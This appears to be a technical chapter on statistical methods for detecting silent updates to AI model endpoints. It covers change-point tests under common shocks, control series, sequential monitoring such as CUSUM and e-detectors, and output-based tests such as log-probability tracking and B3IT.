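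Shared software can affect customers to different degrees. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that users had left idle for more than an hour. Willison (2026) had 11 sessions open when he wrote about the bug, and estimated that he prompts more in such sessions than in new ones.

### The factor model

Maciak and colleagues add common shocks to the panel model:

Y_it = μ_i + δ_i·1{t > τ} + ζ_i ξ_t + σ_i ε_it.

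The new term has two parts. The common factor ξ_t is the shock in run t and is the same for everyone. The loading ζ_i is customer i's sensitivity to it. In the Claude Code example, Willison would have a large loading and a customer without idle sessions a loading of zero. The correlation between two customers in the same run is

ζ_i ζ_j Var(ξ) / √[(σ_i² + ζ_i² Var(ξ))(σ_j² + ζ_j² Var(ξ))].

In the running example, every loading is 1, the shock has variance 0.25 and each customer's own noise has variance 8, so the correlation between two customers' scores is 0.25/8.25, or about 0.03.

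The theorems for the ratio statistic R and the sum-of-squares statistic S require

(Σζ_i)² / Σσ_i² → 0

as the number of customers N grows. Apart from the variance of the shock, this ratio compares the shock's contribution to the total score with the contribution of the customers' own noise. If it approaches zero, the shock eventually becomes negligible and the earlier limit theorem applies.

Loadings with the same sign violate this condition. If every customer has loading ζ and noise σ, the ratio is Nζ²/σ², which grows with N. In the running example, the shock already contributes 3.1 times as much variance to the total as all the customers' own noise. Maciak and colleagues note that the condition holds if each loading shrinks faster than 1/√N, but adding customers to the panel does not reduce an overloaded server's effect on each of them.

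The condition can also hold when customers' scores depend strongly on one another, as long as their loadings cancel. If a shock raises half the customers' scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the total does not change. *Understanding Cross-sectional Dependence in Panel Data* (Basak and Das, 2018) calls dependence strong if the largest eigenvalue of the customers' covariance matrix grows in proportion to N, whether or not the loadings cancel. Roughly, this means some weighted average of the customers' scores stays noisy however many customers there are. Equal positive correlation between all customers' scores meets this definition.

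Dependence between customers is weak if it is confined to small clusters whose size stays fixed as the panel grows. Ten customers who share a consultant's test machine are therefore a minor problem in a large panel. Dependence is a bigger problem if five judges each serve a fifth of all customers, because each judge's cluster grows with the panel.

### Simulations with balanced loadings

Maciak and colleagues tested the method with 50 or 200 panels of 10 or 25 readings. They drew the shocks from a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, or from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional extreme values. With Laplace shocks and independent errors, R and S correctly found no change in 94.9% to 96.7% of cases, close to the intended 95%. With Cauchy shocks, the rate was about 84% to 93%, apart from one value of 95.3% that looks like a misprint.

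The false-alarm rates for R alone were as follows.

| Noise within each panel | Laplace shocks | Cauchy shocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 3.9–5.1% | 11.1–14.9% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring runs | 3.9–6.7% | 7.2–9.8% |
| Size of the noise depends on recent readings | 3.8–5.9% | 13.4–16.1% |

The simulations do not cover customers who all react to a shock in the same direction. Maciak and colleagues drew the loadings uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, so positive and negative loadings largely cancelled. If they had drawn them between 0 and 1, the ratio in their condition would have been about 12.5 for 50 panels and 50 for 200 panels.

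Even the balanced design did not meet the condition. Each loading has variance 1/12, so (Σζ_i)² averages N/12. If every σ_i was 1, the ratio averages 1/12 for any number of panels, so it does not approach zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the false-alarm rate with Cauchy shocks to fall to 5% as N grows. Going from 50 to 200 panels lowered it only slightly.

The Laplace results were good because the shocks were small and independent over time. They had variance 2, so on average they added only a sixth to the variance of the total.

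The power figures are less reliable. With 25 readings, normal errors and Cauchy shocks, the six detection rates for a change in half of the panels are the same for 50 panels as for 200, which suggests a copying error. With ten readings and Laplace shocks, R detected the change in 79% of cases when all 50 panels shifted but in 52% when half of 200 panels shifted. These two settings have the same standardised shift Δ, so they should have similar power.

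### How 100 customers can count as 25

If every pair of customers has correlation ρ, the average of N customers is as noisy as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the running example, this effective number of customers is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.03), or about 25. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 33.

A correlation of 0.03 is hard to notice in any pair of customers, but it has a large effect on a test that assumes independence. An example is a test in which the auditor calculates the noise in the average from the individual customers' scores, then compares the averages before and after a known date at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

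| Customers | Effective number | False alarms | Δ for a one-point drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.9 | 8% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 73% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 91% | 2.0 |

Adding customers makes false alarms more frequent because the auditor's estimate of the noise keeps shrinking while the real noise levels off at 0.5 points.

An auditor can check for a shock of this size by measuring how much the customers' average score varies between runs. Its standard deviation would be 0.28 points if the customers were independent, but with the shock it is 0.57. If there was no update during ten runs, a test of the variance of their averages would detect the difference about 90% of the time.

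The F statistic, which adds up the customers' squared changes, is less sensitive to the shock. The shock makes up only 3% of each customer's variance, so it barely affects F with 100 customers, but with 10,000 customers F would also raise too many false alarms.

### Scaling by variation over time

The ratio test keeps its false-alarm rate if the common shock is normally distributed and independent from run to run. R depends only on the T totals, which are then still normally distributed but with a larger variance, and this variance cancels in the ratio as before. This holds whatever the size of the loadings, even where the test's published condition fails.

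This is the best reason to use the ratio test on API customers instead of an ordinary CUSUM that estimates the noise from individual scores. But the largest t statistic has the same advantage and more power.

Neither test can regain the power that the shock removes. For customers with equal loadings,

Δ = |average shift| / √(σ²/N + ζ² Var(ξ)).

Adding customers shrinks only the first term under the root. For a one-point drop, Δ is 3.5 without the shock and 1.7 with it. With the shock, Δ approaches 2 as the number of customers grows. The test based on the largest t detects the drop about 30% of the time with 100 customers and at most about 40% of the time with any number. For the ratio test, the figures are about 10% and 11%.

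With 100 customers, a drop must now be about 1.7 points for the largest t to detect it with 80% power, and nearly 12 points for the ratio test. Even with unlimited customers, the drop would have to be 1.5 points for the largest t and 10 for the ratio test. The theorem that power approaches 100% as customers join therefore no longer helps with small updates, which can be made detectable only by more runs or less shared noise.

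### Shocks that last for several weeks

A shock that lasts several weeks creates much more autocorrelation in the total than in individual scores. Suppose the shock has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring weeks and the customers' own noise is independent. Each customer's score then has an autocorrelation of only 0.015, because the shock makes up little of its variance. The shock makes up 76% of the total's variance, so the total has an autocorrelation of 0.38.

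The published methods for finding critical values don't account for the shock that customers share in each run. Maciak and colleagues estimate the autocorrelation from individual panels, so they would get a value close to 0.015. The bootstrap resamples whole customers and subtracts each run's average residual across customers, which removes the common shock from the artificial data.

The ratio test would have a false-alarm rate of about 8% in this example if the auditor assumed independent runs. The largest t would have a higher rate because its tail is thinner. Estimating the autocorrelation from the total would be right in principle, but ten totals are too few to do it well.

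### Bad runs and steady drift

Common shocks can also differ greatly from normal noise. Suppose the customers' noise is independent, but a server fault lowers every score in run 4 by 5 points. With 100 customers, the ratio test raises a false alarm about 23% of the time. With 10,000, it almost always does. The fault enlarges the numerator of R but does not affect the last two runs, which form the smallest denominator. The Cauchy shocks in the simulations probably raised the false-alarm rate in the same way.

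If there was no update, R and the largest t approach the values in the next table as the number of customers grows. For ten independent runs, the critical values are about 42 for R and 3.8 for the largest t.

| Common disturbance | R | Largest t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad run 1 | No limit | No limit |
| Bad run 4 | No limit | 1.3 |
| Bad run 10 | 0 | No limit |
| Same small decline every week | 16 | 5.0 |
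| Lasting drop after run 5 | No limit | No limit |

A bad run in the middle of the series makes R misleading but not the largest t, because the run also increases the estimated noise in t. The ratio test does better with a steady decline, such as the one in the Chatbot Arena votes. A plot of the averages would usually show either pattern.

Neither test can distinguish the lasting drop in the last row from a silent update. If a shared judge becomes stricter after run 5, then ζ_i ξ_t is zero before the change and constant afterwards, just like the shift δ_i. Both explanations predict the same scores, so no method that uses only the scores can tell them apart. Adding customers strengthens the evidence that something changed but doesn't help identify the cause.

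### Control series

To separate an update from a lasting common shock, the auditor needs a control series that the shock affects and the update does not. A natural choice is the scores of a model with fixed weights that customers run on the same items, with the same software and judge. The auditor subtracts the control model's score from the tested model's score in every run, then applies the change-point test to the differences.

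Subtracting the control model's score removes a shock that moves both models equally, but it adds the control model's sampling noise. If each customer also runs 200 control items with a pass rate of 80%, the average difference has a variance of 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, compared with 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.33 for the tested model alone. For a one-point drop, Δ rises from 1.7 to 2.5. Adding customers now raises Δ further, and 1,000 of them would give a Δ of 7.9.

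A control model run by too few customers makes an update harder to detect than having no control. If only one customer ran it, its variance of 8 would obscure the update and reduce Δ to about 0.35. A control model that passes nearly every item is also unsuitable, because a fault that lowers the tested model's score by a point may hardly change the control's score.

Customers can avoid the added noise by running an open-weight model with batch-invariant software and always selecting the most probable token. On the same machine and software, the model then gives the same answers every week, so its score moves only if something else in the evaluation changes. If such a change causes the shock and affects both models equally, Δ returns to 3.5.

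The chatbot votes show that a control can work on real data. Without one, 17 of 18 frequently judged models that had not changed seemed to get significantly worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the month's common effect from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair also kept winning the same share of decisive votes. Customers who rely on human graders could therefore ask them to compare new answers with stored ones instead of judging each answer alone.

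An auditor can check a judge without running another model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regrade a fixed set of stored answers with human grades at regular intervals. The answers never change, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. When Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 trials. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method did so in 110 of 120 trials.

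The stored answers have to resemble the customers' own items. The new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the test set that Zhang and Yang built for such checks, but by only 0.11 on the wider set of proposals. An auditor who used the first figure to adjust the proposals' scores would overcorrect. Subtracting a shift also can't fix the scores if the judge now gives nearly everything the same score. The auditor then has to regrade the stored answers from all runs with another judge.

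Each kind of control covers only part of the evaluation.

| Control | Disturbances it covers | Disturbances it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored answers, graded again | Judge and grading software | Test machines and the provider's servers |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machine | The above, plus test machines and edited items | The provider's servers and the network |
| Pinned snapshot from the same provider | Most of the above, plus faults across the provider | Faults on the tested model's own servers |

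The pinned snapshot is the only control that can account for the provider's own systems, but a silent change to those systems may also affect it. If the provider changes a safety classifier for all its models, subtracting the snapshot's score removes the update the auditor wants to find. It is safer to examine the scores of the tested model and the control separately, as well as their difference.

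Customers who use a pinned snapshot can serve as a control group when an alias moves. If 70 of 100 customers follow the alias and 30 do not, the difference between the groups has a Δ of 1.6 for a one-point drop, about the same as the 70 customers give on their own. With 1,000 customers split the same way, the difference has a Δ of 5.1, while the Δ for the group that moved could never exceed 2 on its own.

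### Varying judges and test times

Customers can also reduce common shocks by relying less on shared components, such as a single judge. If the shock in the running example comes from the judge, spreading the 100 customers evenly over five judges with independent shocks raises the effective number of customers from 25 to 63 and Δ from 1.7 to 2.8.

Having several judges also helps to identify the cause of a lasting shift in scores. A model update should affect customers scored by all five judges, whereas a change in one judge affects only a fifth of customers. This works only if the judges are separate, and five services that call the same underlying model count as one judge.

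Spreading out customers' test times protects against short server problems in the same way, as long as each customer keeps to the same hour and weekday. However, the test then loses a little power when an update arrives between two customers' test days.

### Estimating the shocks from the data

Economists often estimate common factors instead of measuring them. The simplest method subtracts the average score across all customers in each run from each customer's score. This removes shocks that affect all customers equally, but it also removes a model update that shifts every customer's score by the same amount. Methods that extract factors from the scores have the same problem, because a step change shared by all customers is a common factor.

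In *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels*, Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund (2021) studied how stock returns in 61 countries responded to news about COVID-19 and dated a change to the first week of April 2020. They estimated the common shocks by averaging the explanatory variables across countries, without using the average return. API customers could estimate common shocks from response times, error rates and control scores. There must be at least as many of these variables as separate shocks, they must respond to the same shocks as the scores, and the update must not affect them.

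Few methods allow both strong dependence and short series. In theory, the estimator by Karavias and colleagues finds the date of a change with T fixed and N growing, but their test for whether a change occurred requires T to grow too. In simulations, the test still performed well with ten time periods and many panels. It is designed to detect changes in how an outcome responds to measured variables, so it would need adapting to detect a plain shift in level.

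The alternatives are more restrictive. According to Karavias and colleagues, the fixed-T test by Antoch and co-authors requires negligible loadings, while several methods that allow large loadings need long series. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) describes an extension to several changes, which also needs both N and T to grow.

With ten runs, an auditor has too little data to estimate many factors. For large data sets, Ditzen and Karavias (2025), in *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects*, advise including factors when in doubt, since unnecessary ones only reduce precision somewhat. In a short series of totals, the t statistic has just eight degrees of freedom for measuring the noise. Each control variable fitted to the data uses one, whereas subtracting a well-chosen control series directly uses none.

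## From a single test to continuous monitoring, and direct tests of the model

The ratio test applies to one finished block of readings. Customers worried about silent updates want to know soon after one happens, so an auditor might want to rerun the test whenever new scores arrive.

### Rerunning the ratio test every day

Suppose customers test the model daily, and the auditor each time calculates R from the latest ten readings and compares it with the critical value of 42. If nothing changes, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 78%.

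The overlap between successive blocks hardly lowers this figure, because a large R usually comes from a near-tie between the last two totals, and that pair changes every day. The largest t depends on all ten readings, nine of which stay the same from one day to the next, so its false alarms tend to cluster and a month is less likely to contain one.

A common way to monitor a model judge is to compare its recent grades with human ones, repeating a 5% test after every new grade. Li found that when nothing had changed, this repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams from one data set and 67% of those from another. When the judge did change, the alarm came too early in 16 of 60 streams from the first data set and 10 of 60 from the second.

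A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate, here 5%, by the number of looks, here 30. Because the tail of R falls like 1/x, the critical value must rise by the same factor, from about 42 to about 1,270. Achieving 80% power at a single look then requires a standardised shift Δ of about 600. Because a change stays inside the ten-run block for several looks, each with a new pair of last totals, the required Δ falls to roughly 150. For the largest t, the same correction raises the critical value from 3.8 to about 6.5 and the required Δ from 3 to about 5.

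Testing separate blocks of ten readings would reduce the 30 looks to three. But R cannot detect a change with fewer than three readings after it, however large the change. If an update arrives after the eighth or ninth run of a block, or between two blocks, the next block begins at the new level and the auditor never detects the update. With overlapping blocks, the auditor could detect it after three more readings at the earliest.

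### A CUSUM that runs continuously

Sequential tests are designed for data that keep arriving. Analysts usually measure their false alarms by the average run length, which is the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed, and their speed by the detection delay, which is the average time between a change and the alarm.

The classical method is Page's CUSUM, which works differently from the running sums in the ratio test. After every run, the auditor measures how many standard deviations the customers' average fell below its normal level, subtracts a small allowance, say 0.5, and adds the result to a running total. The auditor resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, say 5. The total soon recovers from a few low scores that occur by chance, but it keeps growing after a lasting drop.

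In the running example of 100 customers with 200 items each, this CUSUM has an average run length of about 930 runs if the customers' noise is independent. It detects a one-point drop after about two runs on average and a drop of 0.28 points after about ten. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) states that when the distributions before and after the change are known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

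API customers rarely know either distribution exactly. If the auditor estimates the normal level from ten earlier runs, the estimate is typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations. An estimate that is too high by this much reduces the average run length from 930 to about 95. Common shocks cause even more false alarms if the auditor ignores them when calculating the noise. With the 0.5-point shock from the earlier example, the auditor gets a false alarm about every 26 runs.

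In *A Self-Normalized Approach to Sequential Change-Point Detection for Time Series*, Chan, Ng and Yau (2021) apply self-normalisation to sequential monitoring so that they don't have to estimate the noise. They explain that traditional methods depend on a bandwidth, a setting for how much autocorrelation to allow for, and that these methods' false-alarm rates can be far from the target early in the monitoring period.

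*A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (2018) proposes another self-normalised method, for monitoring that ends at a date fixed in advance. Like Shao and Zhang's test for finished series, it calculates the normaliser separately for the data before and after each possible change time.

The false-alarm guarantees for both methods are asymptotic. They apply as the number of readings grows large, so they offer little assurance to customers with eight or ten readings.

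### Monitoring many customers at once

An auditor with separate scores for each customer can combine them in several ways. The methods below start from a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a customer's recent scores fit a shift of an assumed size than no shift. The ratio tends to rise after a shift and fall otherwise.

Tartakovsky and Veeravalli add these ratios across customers and find the change time that gives the largest total. Like the ratio test, this assumes that all customers change at the same time. Unaffected customers can hide the change, because their ratios fall while those of affected customers rise. If 30 of 100 customers have pinned an old snapshot and the others shift by the assumed amount, the total rises only 40% as fast as if all had shifted. If only half shift, it doesn't rise on average.

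Mei instead calculates a CUSUM for each customer and adds the results. Each customer can then have a different change time, which suits a staggered rollout. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, note that this flexibility slows detection when all customers change at the same time. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) describes Mei's rule as approximately optimal when false alarms are very rare. According to Xie and Siegmund, the rule loses this optimality if the assumed distributions are wrong.

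Xie and Siegmund's own method is for changes that affect an unknown minority. They choose a fraction p₀ of customers that they expect to shift, and add up

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(U²/2)),

where U is the customer's total deviation since a possible change time, divided by its standard deviation. The formula sets U to zero if the deviation is in the wrong direction. The method raises an alarm when the sum is large enough for any change time.

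The formula gives little weight to customers with small deviations. If p₀ is 5%, a customer with U = 1, which is unremarkable, adds only 0.03 to the sum. A customer in the running example who loses 10 points reaches U = 5 after two runs and adds 9.5, as much as about 300 customers with U = 1. Xie and Siegmund found the method fairly insensitive to the choice of p₀. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) shows how the shortest possible detection delay depends on the fraction of series that change, and proves that a modified method of this type achieves that delay.

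These methods examine each customer separately, so some customers' gains need not cancel others' losses if the auditor looks for shifts in both directions. But Xie and Siegmund assume that the noise levels are known and the customers are independent. A server fault that slightly lowers every score could therefore raise a false alarm.

### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues developed a method that does not require known distributions or independence over time. It resembles a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each bet starts with one unit of money, and the bettor cannot expect to profit if the claim is true. The value of such a bet is called an e-process.

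Nobody knows when the change will come, so the auditor starts a new bet at every run. Adding up the current values of all the bets gives an e-detector, which the auditor can update with the formula

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1).

Run n multiplies the bets by L_n, which must average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The auditor raises an alarm when M_n reaches 1/α. The average run length is then at least 1/α, or 1,000 runs if α is 0.001.

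After n runs without a change, the auditor has started n bets, each worth at most one unit on average. The expected total at the time of the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of runs until then. The total is at least 1/α at the alarm, so the expected number of runs is also at least 1/α. This bound holds for any amount of data, even if the auditor checks after every run.

The guarantee can be expensive for small changes. Suppose the auditor knows only that the customers' average lies between 0 and 1 and is normally at least 0.80. The boldest permitted bet on a fall uses

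L_n = 1 + 5 × (0.80 − average in run n).

After a one-point drop, each run multiplies the bets by only 1.05. If the drop comes at the start of monitoring, the total takes about 80 runs to reach 1,000, compared with about two runs for Page's CUSUM. The bet cannot take account of how little an average over 100 customers normally varies.

Betting separately on all 20,000 items in a run would reduce the delay to about two runs. This requires each item's pass probability not to depend on the other items' results, and a shock common to the whole run would violate that. The slower method tolerates such shocks, so the auditor has to choose between faster detection and tolerance of noise shared within a run.

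An average run length of 1,000 still allows a false alarm in the first month. For a stricter guarantee, the auditor can give later bets smaller stakes, so that the stakes add up to at most one unit. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, but the detection delay grows slowly with the time of the change.

Li's method for monitoring judges uses bets of this kind. In the experiment where repeated testing raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams, the betting method raised them in 3%. It detected a real change of judge model in 97% of streams. A traditional detector that Li calibrated on 60 unchanged streams detected the same change in 8%.

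### Comparing the model's outputs

A test based on scores discards most of the information in the model's answers. Two versions can pass the same share of items and still word their answers differently or assign different probabilities to the next token. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model changed can compare the wording or the probabilities directly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of complete answers to the same prompts, one from the endpoint and the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same endpoint earlier. For each pair of answers, they count the positions at which both have the same token. If the model is the same, answers from different samples should match about as often as answers within a sample. To judge whether the difference between these match rates is too large to be chance, they can shuffle the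 answers between the samples many times and recalculate it each time.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, such as quantised ones. It had much less power against models with 16-bit weights, which reduce precision less. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but repeating it every hour would be expensive.

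Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025, needs only one token of output per request. The auditor sends the letter "x" and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the auditor collects several responses before and after a possible change and averages each token's log probability within each group. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two groups' averages. The auditor again shuffles the responses between the groups to estimate how large the statistic would be by chance.

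Chauvin and colleagues compared the methods on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They measured AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
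| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Its main limitation is that few endpoints return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints returned them. The method can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

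### Suspected changes on real endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues found their 37 suspected changes by running log-probability tracking hourly on 189 endpoints for more than four months. The changes affected 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models. OpenAI, Azure and xAI together had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

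Hourly monitoring again raises the problem of repeated testing. The project made roughly 375,000 comparisons, so a 5% test would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed. Chauvin and colleagues instead required the statistic to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and to be large in absolute terms. This makes false alarms unlikely, but they could not measure their rate because only the providers know when the models changed.

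They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. At least one detected change was probably harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to how the software splits text. *Silent Updates* found that none of nine major providers published enough information for outsiders to verify that the model being served is the one described in its safety evaluations.

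### Inputs on the border between two answers

In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues introduced B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the model's answers. It uses temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose its most probable token. For most inputs, a tiny change to the model does not affect that choice. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, a tiny change can make the model choose one of them every time. Chauvin and colleagues call such inputs border inputs, and prove that their sensitivity to small changes grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

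The auditor can find border inputs by trial and error, sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues sampled five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and three times each for every later check. If an input used to produce two answers about equally often and now always produces the same one, the model has probably changed.

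Three samples are too few to judge whether the answers to one input have changed. If two answers are still equally likely, all three samples agree a quarter of the time, which looks like a change. With five such inputs, at least one would appear to have changed in 76% of checks. B3IT therefore averages the differences over all five inputs. When monitoring real endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues also required the difference to last at least four days.

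In tests on altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, the next best method that uses only the model's answers, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much. B3IT found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many inputs it tried and whether the budget covered the model's reasoning tokens. It failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which included the first output token.

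Over 23 days, they detected lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints, a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. Together AI's changelog for 29 January 2026 confirms one of the eight, showing that the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

### Newer tests of 2026

Other tests are designed to identify the model as well as detect a change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, which are companies that resell access to other providers' models. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours and compare its choices with those from a trusted endpoint.

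An audit with five questions and 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. If the relay's answers differ, the auditor can compare them with those of other known models to find the likely substitute. The method can also estimate what share of requests goes to the substitute, which would help measure a partial rollout. However, changing the system prompt or sampling settings can make the test reject an unchanged model.

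*Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports the difference between two endpoints within one period separately from drift between periods, and the two measures can rank endpoints differently. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes that tracking border inputs reveals a change from the starting point but not which model the endpoint originally served. If a relay substitutes a cheaper model from the first day, B3IT would not detect the substitution.

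No output test can prove that a model has not changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers. It warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify that the reseller serves the official model.

### What output tests and score panels can detect

An output test can use a single account to detect a change for a few dollars a year or less, but it doesn't show whether the change matters. A new graphics processor and a serious loss of coding ability can both raise an alarm. Score panels measure the effect on tasks customers care about, but they need many customers to detect small effects.

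Panels can also cover routes that a single account never uses. When Anthropic's routing bug began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A daily B3IT check sends 15 requests, so if routing were random, 89% of checks would have missed the affected servers. But routing was sticky, so an auditor's account might have missed them every day. Tests of the API would also have missed the later changes to Claude Code.

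A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the letter "x" as a monitoring request and treat it differently. Customers' own test items look more like normal traffic. Terms of service could hinder both kinds of monitoring. *Silent Updates* found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking or have rules against competitive use that may discourage it.

### Using an output test to date the change

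Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap alarm that triggers a closer investigation. That investigation could use customers' score panels. No published work appears to have combined the two, so the following figures are calculated from the running example.

1. The auditor monitors every platform and model name in the panel with an output test.
2. When the output test raises an alarm, the auditor notes the date and waits for a number of further runs fixed in advance.
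3. The auditor compares the customers' average scores before and after that date with a two-sample t test, leaving out any run during which the change was under way.

The t test no longer searches for the change, so its critical value for ten runs falls from about 3.8 to 2.3. The table gives the Δ needed for 80% power with ten independent runs. A dash means no shift is large enough.

| Runs after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
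| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t test at a known date | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Largest t | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Ratio test | – | – | 44 | 20 |

With five runs on each side and 100 independent customers, the dated test could detect a drop of about 0.6 points, compared with 0.85 for the largest t and 5.8 for the ratio test. Detecting a 0.6-point drop would take more than twice as many customers with the largest t and about 100 times as many with the ratio test. With the common shock of 0.5 points, the smallest detectable drop is 1.2 points for the dated test and 1.7 for the largest t.

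The gain is larger for continuous monitoring. An auditor who calculates the largest t on 30 days needs a Δ of about 5, while one who waits for an alarm can run a single test with a Δ of 2. The output test must still account for repeated looks, but the auditor can do this cheaply by collecting more samples. If there are several alarms, the auditor has to divide the 5% among them.

The dated test also shortens the wait. A one-point drop has a Δ of 3.5 in the running example, so the auditor could detect it with 80% power after a single run. Waiting for two or three runs is safer, because one low reading could come from a temporary fault.

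### When the date is wrong or missing

An output test uses separate requests, so the date it gives does not depend on the sampling noise in the customers' scores. A temporary server fault could still trigger the alarm and lower the scores at the same time. The auditor should therefore check that the output test still shows a difference throughout the later runs.

If the auditor splits the scores one run late, after the sixth of ten runs when the change came after the fifth, the power at a Δ of 2 falls from 80% to about 50%. Hourly log-probability tracking should locate the change accurately enough for weekly panels, because it compares two neighbouring 24-hour periods and the difference is largest when the boundary between them falls at the change.

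In a staggered rollout, the update date on the auditor's account may be wrong for other customers. An auditor with an account on each platform can find a separate date for each one and align the customer groups by those dates, as with a published rollout calendar. This does not help if the provider moves customers on the same platform at different times.

The output test can also miss a change altogether. To guard against this, the auditor could allow the dated test a false-alarm rate of 4% and reserve 1% for a test of the largest t at the end of the ten runs. The dated test would then need a Δ of 2.1 instead of 2.0, and the test of the largest t would need a Δ of about 4.

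Using both kinds of test also helps identify the cause of a shift. A stricter judge would lower the panel scores but would not affect the output test, which doesn't use the judge. A drop in the scores without an alarm from the output test therefore suggests a problem with the evaluation, or a change on a route that the output test does not cover. If there is an alarm but the average score stays the same, the update may have helped some customers and harmed others. The auditor can check this by summing the squares of the customers' changes, which is much easier when the date of the update is known.
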